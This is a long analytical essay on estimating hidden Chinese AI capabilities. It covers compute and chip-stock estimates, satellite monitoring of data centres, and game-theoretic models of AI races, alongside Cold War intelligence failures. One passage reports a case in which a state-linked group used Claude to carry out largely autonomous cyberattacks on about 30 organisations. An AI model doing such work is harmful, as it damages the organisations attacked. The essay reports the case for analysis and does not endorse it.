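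Z.ai seems to have taken the claims seriously, because it used Mythos 5 as the standard for GLM-5.3. But it had no public way to run Mythos 5 and presumably copied the scores from Anthropic, so its table does not independently confirm the claims. The worry that Reuters' sources described among Chinese officials does not confirm them either, since a cautious government would prepare for a threat it considered only possible. Security fixes in public software would be better evidence, because anyone can read the old and new code, confirm that the flaw was real and judge how hard it was to find.

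Publishing the flaw before a fix is ready would help attackers, so a developer can publish a cryptographic commitment instead. The developer writes a report on the flaw, adds a long random number and runs the text through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. It then publishes only the string. Nobody can practically recover the report from the string or write a different report that produces the same one. After the fix, the developer publishes the report and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the developer had exactly this text when it published the string.

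A commitment proves that the developer had a description of the flaw by a certain date, but it cannot show that a model found the flaw without human help. A developer could also commit to a hundred guesses and reveal only the five that turned out to be right. Assessors should therefore count the commitments when they are published and ask about any that the developer never reveals.

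## Estimating systems that are never shown

If a developer or government shows nothing, assessors have no claims to evaluate. But training a large model takes thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and skilled people, and using the finished model may leave traces. Assessors can use estimates of the available chips, electricity and staff to judge what could have been built, then look for signs that it was.

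### From chips to training compute

The usual starting point is training compute:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a hidden laboratory has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100 at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, the chips together do 4 × 10^18 operations per second. A 90-day training run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it would use about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

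An outsider will rarely know the number of chips or the utilisation. The table varies both and keeps the same chip speed and 90 days:

| Chips | 20% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 20,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 50,000 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 11.7 × 10^25 | 15.6 × 10^25 |

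The highest figure is 20 times the lowest. If the run could also have lasted anywhere from 45 to 180 days, the ratio grows to 80.

For comparison, Epoch estimates that the largest released Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a figure ChinaTalk cited in October 2026. A secret project that ran 10,000 good chips for three months could therefore have used more than any of them.

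The estimates for released models are uncertain too. An older list by Epoch AI gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and a low-precision estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GLM-4-Plus. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. In tests on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. The method can't be used on a hidden model, because a hidden model has no published scores.

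### How many chips China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, estimates the total number of AI chips that Chinese organisations can use. Because the chips differ in performance, it converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) using their rated speed at 8-bit precision.

| Source of chips | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
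| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Indictments and press investigations |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Tenders and reports on data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A day later ChinaTalk published a separate estimate of about 2.8 million as well, based on how much computing China's AI industry seems to need. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing. The match is somewhat reassuring, but two rough estimates with wide ranges can agree by luck, and the ChinaTalk analyst admitted to a lot of guessing.

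A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, cited by ChinaTalk, allows another check. It put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations.

Outsiders know legal imports best, because the sellers are public companies, and are less certain about Chinese production. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tighter controls, cites American officials' estimate that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, credits Huawei with about 1.25 million chips since early 2024. Part of the difference may come from chips made outside China. The committee reports that the Taiwanese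 manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million chip components for a Chinese design firm, which passed them to Huawei. Huawei's production is also limited by the scarcity of high-bandwidth memory, which it needs to finish its processors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Rated speed can also overstate the performance of Chinese chips. The German research institute MERICS wrote in *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, which uses data from 2024 and 2025, that Huawei's 910B roughly matched an older Nvidia chip in rated performance but crashed often in use. Huawei has since released newer chips, and Z.ai claims to have trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei hardware alone. Even so, an assessor who applies Nvidia's utilisation to a Huawei cluster may still overestimate the cluster's output.

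The hard part of estimating chip smuggling is guessing how much has gone undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, which would imply a total between 375,000 and 3 million. It then discounts allegations that may be false and combines the result with an estimate from the resale market inside China. Its median is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A single case can change such estimates substantially. When American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips worth about $2.5 billion, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

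Customs records offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though differences in how customs offices classify goods could also contribute to it.

Rented chips are the least certain part of the total. According to press reports cited by the House committee, ByteDance was using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, equal to roughly 90,000 H100e. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say. Rented chips are probably suitable for large training runs despite delays over long distances, since the chips in a run mainly need fast connections to each other. ChinaTalk suggested that the delays make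 them unsuitable, which a reader disputed. The committee also reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. A Chinese ministry would still have good reason to keep a secret model off foreign servers.

These totals are too imprecise to rule out a hidden project. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold in Beijing's draft export rules, would need about 32,000 chips as fast as the H100, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is just over 1% of China's estimated stock.

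Developing the model would take much more compute than the final run alone, however. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts final runs' share of this spending at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. At those rates, a laboratory starting from scratch would need four to ten times the compute of the final run, or about 5 to 12% of China's stock for three months. That would be harder to take from other users unnoticed. A project that took over an existing company's experiments and staff could avoid most of the extra compute.

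### What a satellite can see

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large data centers are hard to hide, because their thousands of hot chips need huge cooling machines that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI finds the sites through satellite images, news, company announcements and social media. It estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment, and its computing capacity from the power and the type of chip.

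Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* put a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips in August 2026. Epoch judged that buildings were operating from coloured smears on the cooling fans, which suggest that the fans were turning, and in one case from cars parked outside. It took vapour above the cooling towers as a sign that another building was still running.

Because the images did not show the chips, Epoch inferred from company disclosures and what was available at the time that they were Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. It also assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, a reported figure for the wider area. The estimate depends heavily on the chip type. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that runs 1.1 million H100e of newer Nvidia chips on 946 megawatts, or about 0.85 kilowatts per H100e. The estimate for Horinger works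 out to 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. If Horinger held the same chips as Colossus 2, its 170 megawatts could support about 200,000 H100e, two and a half times the published estimate.

Satellite images also don't show what the chips are doing. A data centre's fans turn the same way whether it is recommending videos, answering customers or training a model for the army. A training run that used all of Horinger at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Colossus 2 serves three companies, according to Epoch, and a Chinese analyst could not tell from satellite images which company was using which racks.

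Satellite estimates also depend on public documents. Chinese analysts can read permits and company disclosures for American sites, but fewer such documents are public for Chinese sites. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available Chinese data as a lower bound and omit Chinese plans from their chart of future clusters. Analysts would have even less information about a site built for secrecy, unless an agreement let inspectors inside.

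### Why compute does not fix capability

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in capability. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The largest Chinese models of 2026 took about the same amount and are far more capable.

Much of the difference comes from better methods. Researchers at Epoch and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. On that trend, 2 × 10^25 FLOP achieves as much after two years as eight times that amount did at the start. But the researchers' margin of error ran from five to 14 months, so the gain over two years could be anywhere from 3-fold to 28-fold. Even an assessor who knew the exact chip count would be unsure of the result by nearly a factor of ten.

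Chinese developers have had strong reasons to economise. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that they activate only part of a model at a time, shorten its calculations and store its numbers less precisely. They have also used distillation, but Chan argues that it can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain their progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Yet according to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. An assessor looking only at spending would probably have expected a longer lag.

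Post-training (further training of an existing base model, as with GLM-5.3) adds to the uncertainty. A security ministry could post-train a model that anyone can download, using far less compute than it would need to train a new base model.

Some of these shortcuts work better for catching up than for leading. A developer can distil only from models it can access, so distillation gives little help to a project that is already ahead of all of them. Compute therefore limits a secret system well ahead of the known frontier more than it limits a secret copy of last year's best model.

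### Traces of a hidden project

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals and noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the silence probably meant they were working on a bomb. He was right, but he could not tell from the journals how far the work had got.

The same clue is weaker in AI. Researchers often stop publishing when they join a company that keeps its methods private. Travel is also hard to interpret. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, but Chinese companies kept releasing open models. The disappearance of a dozen specialists with complementary skills from papers and conferences within a few months would be more suspicious, if none turned up at a known employer.

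Patents become public late because China normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, and it handles defence patents in secret. A patent may also describe something nobody has built. Leaks can be more specific. In one leaked transcript, a speaker named Liang discusses DeepSeek's computing infrastructure and Huawei's hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compares his claims with technical papers and supply-chain data. Leaked figures need this kind of checking because the speaker may be wrong or may be trying to impress the audience.

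Cyberattacks are the sign of a hidden model that worries governments most, but they are weak evidence of who built it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with little human involvement. An investigator who saw only the victims' networks might have concluded that China had a powerful hacking model of its own. The evidence for a hidden model would be much stronger if a series of attacks exploited many previously unknown flaws, at a pace no human team could match and beyond what any available model could do.

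### What the Chinese army buys

The Chinese army publishes many of its tenders. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen army tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. At least some military units were therefore building on models that foreign laboratories can download and test.

The most systematic studies come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou in September 2025, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were prominent among the winners, but younger private companies and universities also won many contracts. CSET's 2021 study *Harnessed Lightning*, by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, found 343 AI contracts among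 more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and estimated that China's army spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and software for analysing intelligence, planning maintenance and recognising targets.

These records omit classified purchases, so they are better evidence of what ordinary units want than of the army's most advanced systems. Sellers may also call simple software "intelligent" to win a contract.

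A contract also doesn't mean the army has a working weapon. The supplier has to deliver the system, which then has to work with the army's radios, sensors and databases. Soldiers have to learn when to trust it, and it has to keep working when an enemy jams or deceives it. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET report, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in which defence experts complained of problems with data, networks and testing. The experts might have exaggerated to win research money, but they were writing for Chinese readers and had little reason to reassure Americans. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its army has little recent combat data for training AI systems.

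Evidence that a system has been fielded would include manuals, maintenance contracts, repeat orders and exercises in which ordinary units use it. Repeat orders are especially useful, because a buyer is less likely to order more of something that failed.

### A top model kept inside laboratories and ministries

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, describes three possible outcomes when a Chinese laboratory builds a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Its example is an invented Z.ai model called GLM 6. Z.ai might release GLM 6 openly, it might give ministries and trusted companies access first and the public access much later, or the state might keep the model.

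In the last story, Beijing requires companies to report major updates and give the government exclusive access. Security agencies test GLM 6 and find it exceptional. After long talks, Z.ai installs the real model inside government and releases a weakened version to the public. Other Chinese laboratories hand over much of their computing power. From outside, Z.ai looks like a normal company that still publishes research and consumer models. Foreigners hear rumours but have no proof until attacks begin on countries with weaker defences than the United States.

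The four writers disagreed about how likely each outcome was:

| Writer | Open release | Staged release | Kept by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

All these figures assume that a Chinese company builds such a model. The chance that a secret one already exists would be lower, unless a company had certainly built one. The writers had debated the question with each other, so an average of their figures would be little better evidence than one informed guess.

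Irene based her 45% estimate partly on history. China kept its nuclear and satellite programme highly classified in its early years, and under the "Third Front" policy it built whole industrial cities in remote regions, out of American and Soviet sight. She argued that a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory, since nobody knows which chips are in China's data centres or how heavily those chips are used. Chinese officials had also begun to stress preventing AI risks before they spread.

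She acknowledged that staffing is the weak point in this plan. China has a limited number of leading AI researchers, who know one another well, and many have lived abroad. The state might be wary of bringing them into secret work but would have no one else. In her scenario, the government therefore absorbs part of Z.ai instead of founding a secret laboratory.

Her colleagues doubted that the state would want to take over. Jordan thought Xi Jinping had learned from his earlier crackdown on technology companies that he could not rely on the state to produce such breakthroughs. Lily made a similar point about the private sector's success. Aqib noted that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 after Mythos appeared, apparently without close official scrutiny, and that Kimi K3's release had gone just as smoothly.

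The weapons precedent is evidence that China can keep a project secret, but weaker evidence that it would choose to do so with AI. A bomb has no civilian customers, while a company that hides its best model loses sales, and its rivals may release something similar within months. Events since July are mixed. GLM-5.3 came out with open weights, but Tencent weakened Hy4 before releasing it, and Z.ai was still holding back GLM-5.5 in late November. This pattern could be the start of a secret takeover or an ordinary delay.

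### When silence counts

An assessor who looks for a secret model and finds nothing can use Bayes' rule again. If no secret model exists, there is nothing to find, so silence is almost certain (leaving false alarms aside). If one does exist, the chance of silence is one minus the chance that the search would have found it:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − chance of detection)

| Starting probability | 10% chance of detection | 50% | 80% | 95% |
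|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| 40% | 38% | 25% | 12% | 3% |

Finding no sign of a secret model is strong evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one. An analyst who reads English-language news and waits for an announcement probably has less than a 10% chance of noticing a secret model, so finding nothing should barely lower the estimated chance that one exists. Epoch AI warns that its coverage may be worse for Chinese models than for others, even after a special effort to find them.

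The absence of leaks is also stronger evidence against older projects. If a hidden project has a 5% chance of being exposed each month, independently of earlier months, the chance that it has been exposed is 14% after three months and 71% after two years. If the initial estimate that such a project exists is 20%, the absence of leaks would lower it only to about 18% for a three-month-old project, but to about 7% for a two-year-old one. It is therefore decent evidence against a large separate laboratory that has run for years, but almost none against a model that a known company finished last month and has not announced.

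If finding a trace of a hidden system would raise the probability that it exists, finding no trace must lower it, at least slightly. Some people instead become more suspicious when they find nothing, because they treat silence as a sign of good secrecy. That is inconsistent if a trace would also make them more suspicious.

In 1964, American intelligence underestimated how soon China would test a nuclear bomb. That August, analysts concluded from satellite photographs that China had a test site at Lop Nur that could be ready in about two months. But they had not found enough production of nuclear material, so they judged that a test would probably not come before the end of the year. China exploded its first bomb on October 16. The analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, whose production they had underestimated. They interpreted the photographs of the site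 correctly but gave too much weight to the lack of evidence for production. An analyst who judges a country's AI capabilities by counting known Nvidia clusters could make the same mistake about a model trained on smuggled or Chinese chips.

### Hidden models on both sides

American laboratories also have models that outsiders cannot test, such as Mythos and the one behind OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts. A Chinese assessor therefore faces the same uncertainty, but with much more computing power involved. If all of Colossus 2 worked on a single training run at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

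A simple formula shows how far delays before release can shift the lag:

lag between laboratories = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

Epoch's average lag between American and Chinese releases is seven months. If developers in each country delay release by one to six months, the lag between laboratories could be anywhere from two to 12 months. A secret Chinese model would be ahead of the best unreleased American one only if its developer had held it back more than seven months longer than the American developer had held back its own. That is possible, but a project kept secret for that long would have had more time to leave traces.

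## How uncertainty about a rival changes a race

When a rival could be two months or a year behind, a government that fears the shorter lag may push its developers to hurry, which can mean less testing. Researchers who have modelled such races find that better information sometimes intensifies them instead of calming them. The Cold War shows what can happen when the information is wrong.

### Why talk does not settle who is stronger

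The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational governments ever fight, since war is costly and both sides could do better by settling beforehand. One of his two answers is that each state has private information about its capabilities and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it.

Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think A would win 60% of the time, A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. But if A thinks its chance of winning is 80% and B thinks A's chance is 50%, A will accept no less than 70 and B will concede no more than 60. They can't agree, even though a war would still cost them 20 in total.

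Country A could explain to its rival, country B, why it is so confident, but B would have little reason to believe the explanation. A would say the same if it were bluffing, because a reputation for strength gets it a better settlement. If A has a real advantage, it may prefer to hide that advantage so that B cannot copy it or prepare a defence.

Fearon's other answer is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain they both prefer. A country that will soon be much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, even if its rival knows exactly how strong it will be. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the greater danger in a race for superintelligence and that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war. More accurate estimates of capability would do little to reduce that risk.

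Erik Gartzke replied in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Many rivals misjudge each other without fighting, and Gartzke compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Trading safety for speed

The technology itself can also make a race dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

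A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth slightly less than s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team is indifferent when

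s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

A leader that chooses more safety than this gives the second team a reason to overtake it, and one that chooses less takes extra risk without any benefit. A leader whose lead is at least e can choose full safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The second team would have to lower its own safety level below 0.2 to overtake, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If enmity were 0.25, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.8.

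### When the leader misjudges its lead

Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams know the lead exactly. The table extends their model to a leader that may misjudge its lead. The true lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader sets its safety level based on the lead it thinks it has, and the second team, which knows the true lead, responds.

| Lead the leader believes it has | Safety it chooses | Response of the second team | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff |
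|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Cannot overtake | 80% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.4 | Gains nothing by overtaking | 60% | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Overtakes with safety just under 0.6 | Just over 40% | About 0.3 |

The leader that overestimates its rival wins, but it halves its safety level to guard against a challenge the rival could not have made. If the leader instead underestimates its rival, it loses, but a disaster is less likely than if it had judged the rival correctly, because the second team can win while staying fairly careful.

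In this example, fear hurts even the leader more than overconfidence does, but this depends on enmity. At e = 1, a leader that thinks its lead is half its actual size gets 0.1, while one that thinks it is double gets nothing. Officials who consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster therefore have a reason to err on the side of fear, although everyone else bears the added risk.

### How more knowledge can raise the danger

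Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows all of them. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill and resources matter more than skipped precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
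|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. A team that doesn't know its own capability expects to win half the time. If it cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut lowers the chance of success by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(2e), so the team chooses full safety in five of the table's six rows.

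The paper suggests that AI research in 2013 was close to this state, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers in 2026 can at least see how their models score against released rivals, so the last two columns are more useful to compare.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful. A reckless winner is then likely only if both teams are weak, and the chance of this falls as 1/μ². If teams also know each other's capabilities, two strong teams take risks too when their capabilities are close. The chance of a close race falls only as 1/μ, so at high μ the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities.

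Openness is safer when enmity is lower and μ is low, as in the fourth row. According to the paper's abstract, more information increases the danger, but the paper's formulas support this only for some combinations of enmity and capability.

The result also depends on strong assumptions. The team with the higher score always wins, so in a close race even a tiny cut in safety can decide the outcome. Only one team wins, and its AI is tested only once. Teams may be uncertain, but they know the true range of capabilities, so they are never systematically wrong about a rival in the way governments have been.

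### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model a state's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in performance))

This is the same S-shaped curve that CAISI uses to score models. The number m measures how decisive the race is. When m is low, the weaker state often wins by luck, and when it is very high, the better performer almost always wins.

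The effect is easiest to see when two states know they are exactly equal. If one of them cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also costs it ε in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal at s = 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, this gives:

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.2 | Safety when two equal states know they are equal |
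|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1 |
| 4 | 69% | 1 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.2 |
| No luck at all | 100% | 0 |

When luck strongly affects who wins a race, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety, so even equal rivals stay careful. Learning that a rival is close then does little harm, while learning that it is far ahead or behind still eases the pressure on both states to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that openness is usually safer than secrecy, except in very decisive races, where luck matters little.

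In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, openness becomes the riskier condition at about m = 6. Other settings would move that point, and the difference can be small. With the same settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe a race without luck, give a risk of about 49% whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities.

It is unclear how high m is for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low early in a race, when nobody knows what will work, and rises as the goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk considerably. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities would be safest early on and become riskier towards the end. States act on what they believe about m, so exaggerated claims that the finish is near could make them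 less careful.

The paper also considers races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so both take fewer. These races resemble AI development more closely than a race with a single test does, because several developers run and release powerful models.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar curve for two countries competing to build superintelligence and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. In its model, as uncertainty about the technology disappears, even the smallest lead becomes enough to guarantee a win.

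A wide gap may not always make a race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier version of that work found a wider gap more dangerous when hostility was high. A state that learns it is far behind a bitter enemy might use the technology despite the risk, because it has little left to lose.

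### Finding out whether a rival has slowed down

Rivals in a real race can speed up or slow down as they learn about each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both face the risk of a disaster that ends their profits.

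In one version of the race, each developer keeps its models hidden for a time L before releasing them. A firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can race for that long before its rival notices, and builds a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If g is one half and L is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development.

Secrecy matters most when the risk of disaster is moderate, because both firms will then hold back only if L, the time it takes to detect a breach, is short enough. If the risk is low, they won't keep to a slowdown however quickly they would detect a breach. If it is high enough, holding back can be an equilibrium however long models stay hidden. Between these extremes, a higher risk allows a longer lag. Under the paper's formula, with the profit, discount and safety settings from one of its examples and a constant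 disaster rate, the longest lag that still allows restraint is about seven times as long at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.6.

Two months earlier, the same economists reached a more complicated conclusion in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In their model, a firm that stops developing cannot restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If this delay tends to be too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until a disaster occurs.

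Faster news can also make things worse if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. Suppose both plan to stop on the same day. When news is slow, a firm that keeps going until it has proof that the other has stopped runs a large risk while it waits, so it is better off stopping as planned. Faster news makes waiting less risky, and then neither firm stops. A firm is better off stopping first and relying on its rival to follow only when news travels faster still. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8% chance of ever stopping. An average news delay of between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 of the model's time units is worse in that example than either a shorter or a longer one.

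Experimental evidence on these questions is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and unsafe moves raised that player's own risk of a setback.

The experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe move were roughly 1.8 times as high after their rival had chosen it. There was weaker evidence that players who were behind took more risks, and it was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. All players could observe their rival's moves, so the experiment cannot show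 whether hiding them would have made the race safer.

### The bomber gap

In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new long-range bomber, which NATO called the Bison, over an airfield near Moscow in front of foreign attachés. According to the usual account, ten planes flew past, turned around out of sight and came back with eight more, so observers counted 28 planes instead of 18.

American analysts were already worried about Soviet production. Declassified National Intelligence Estimates from the mid-1950s, which were the joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies, projected that the Soviet Union would have 500 or more heavy bombers by about 1960, but it had fewer than 200 in service by then.

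In 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. That July, American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union, and their photographs showed no Bison bombers at nine long-range bomber bases. US estimates of the Soviet bomber force came down over the next few years. Because the flights were secret, Eisenhower could not use the photographs to reassure the public, and by 1960 the United States had more than 500 B-52 bombers.

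The United States behaved like a leader that underestimates its lead. The immediate result was higher spending and a larger arsenal, not skipped precautions, so the case supports only part of the theory. If the Soviet Union intended the fly-past to discourage an American build-up, it had the opposite effect.

### The missile gap

The next false alarm concerned intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1957 the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of these missiles as early as 1959, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, US intelligence agencies judged it could have 500 within about four years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

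In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned its first film from orbit. As more photographs arrived, American estimates of Soviet missile launchers fell. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies put the number at 50 to 100, and in September at 10 to 25. Even the September estimate was too high. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the 1961 totals at four Soviet missiles and 40 American ones.

By September Kennedy had already asked Congress to speed up two missile programmes. The build-up continued for years after the correction, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. The false estimate can't be the only cause. The programmes also had support in Congress and the armed forces, and officials wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack.

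Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile gap as an example of racing under secrecy, and suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by credibly sharing its capabilities. But the states in their model are uncertain about their rivals, not systematically wrong about them, whereas in 1957 the United States was mistaken about the Soviet Union and acted as if it were behind. Khrushchev also had little reason to reveal how few missiles he had while bluffing seemed to give him influence.

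Learning that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons reassured Washington, but publicizing the lead may have made Moscow more willing to take risks. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how large the lead was. Many historians think this exposure was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year.

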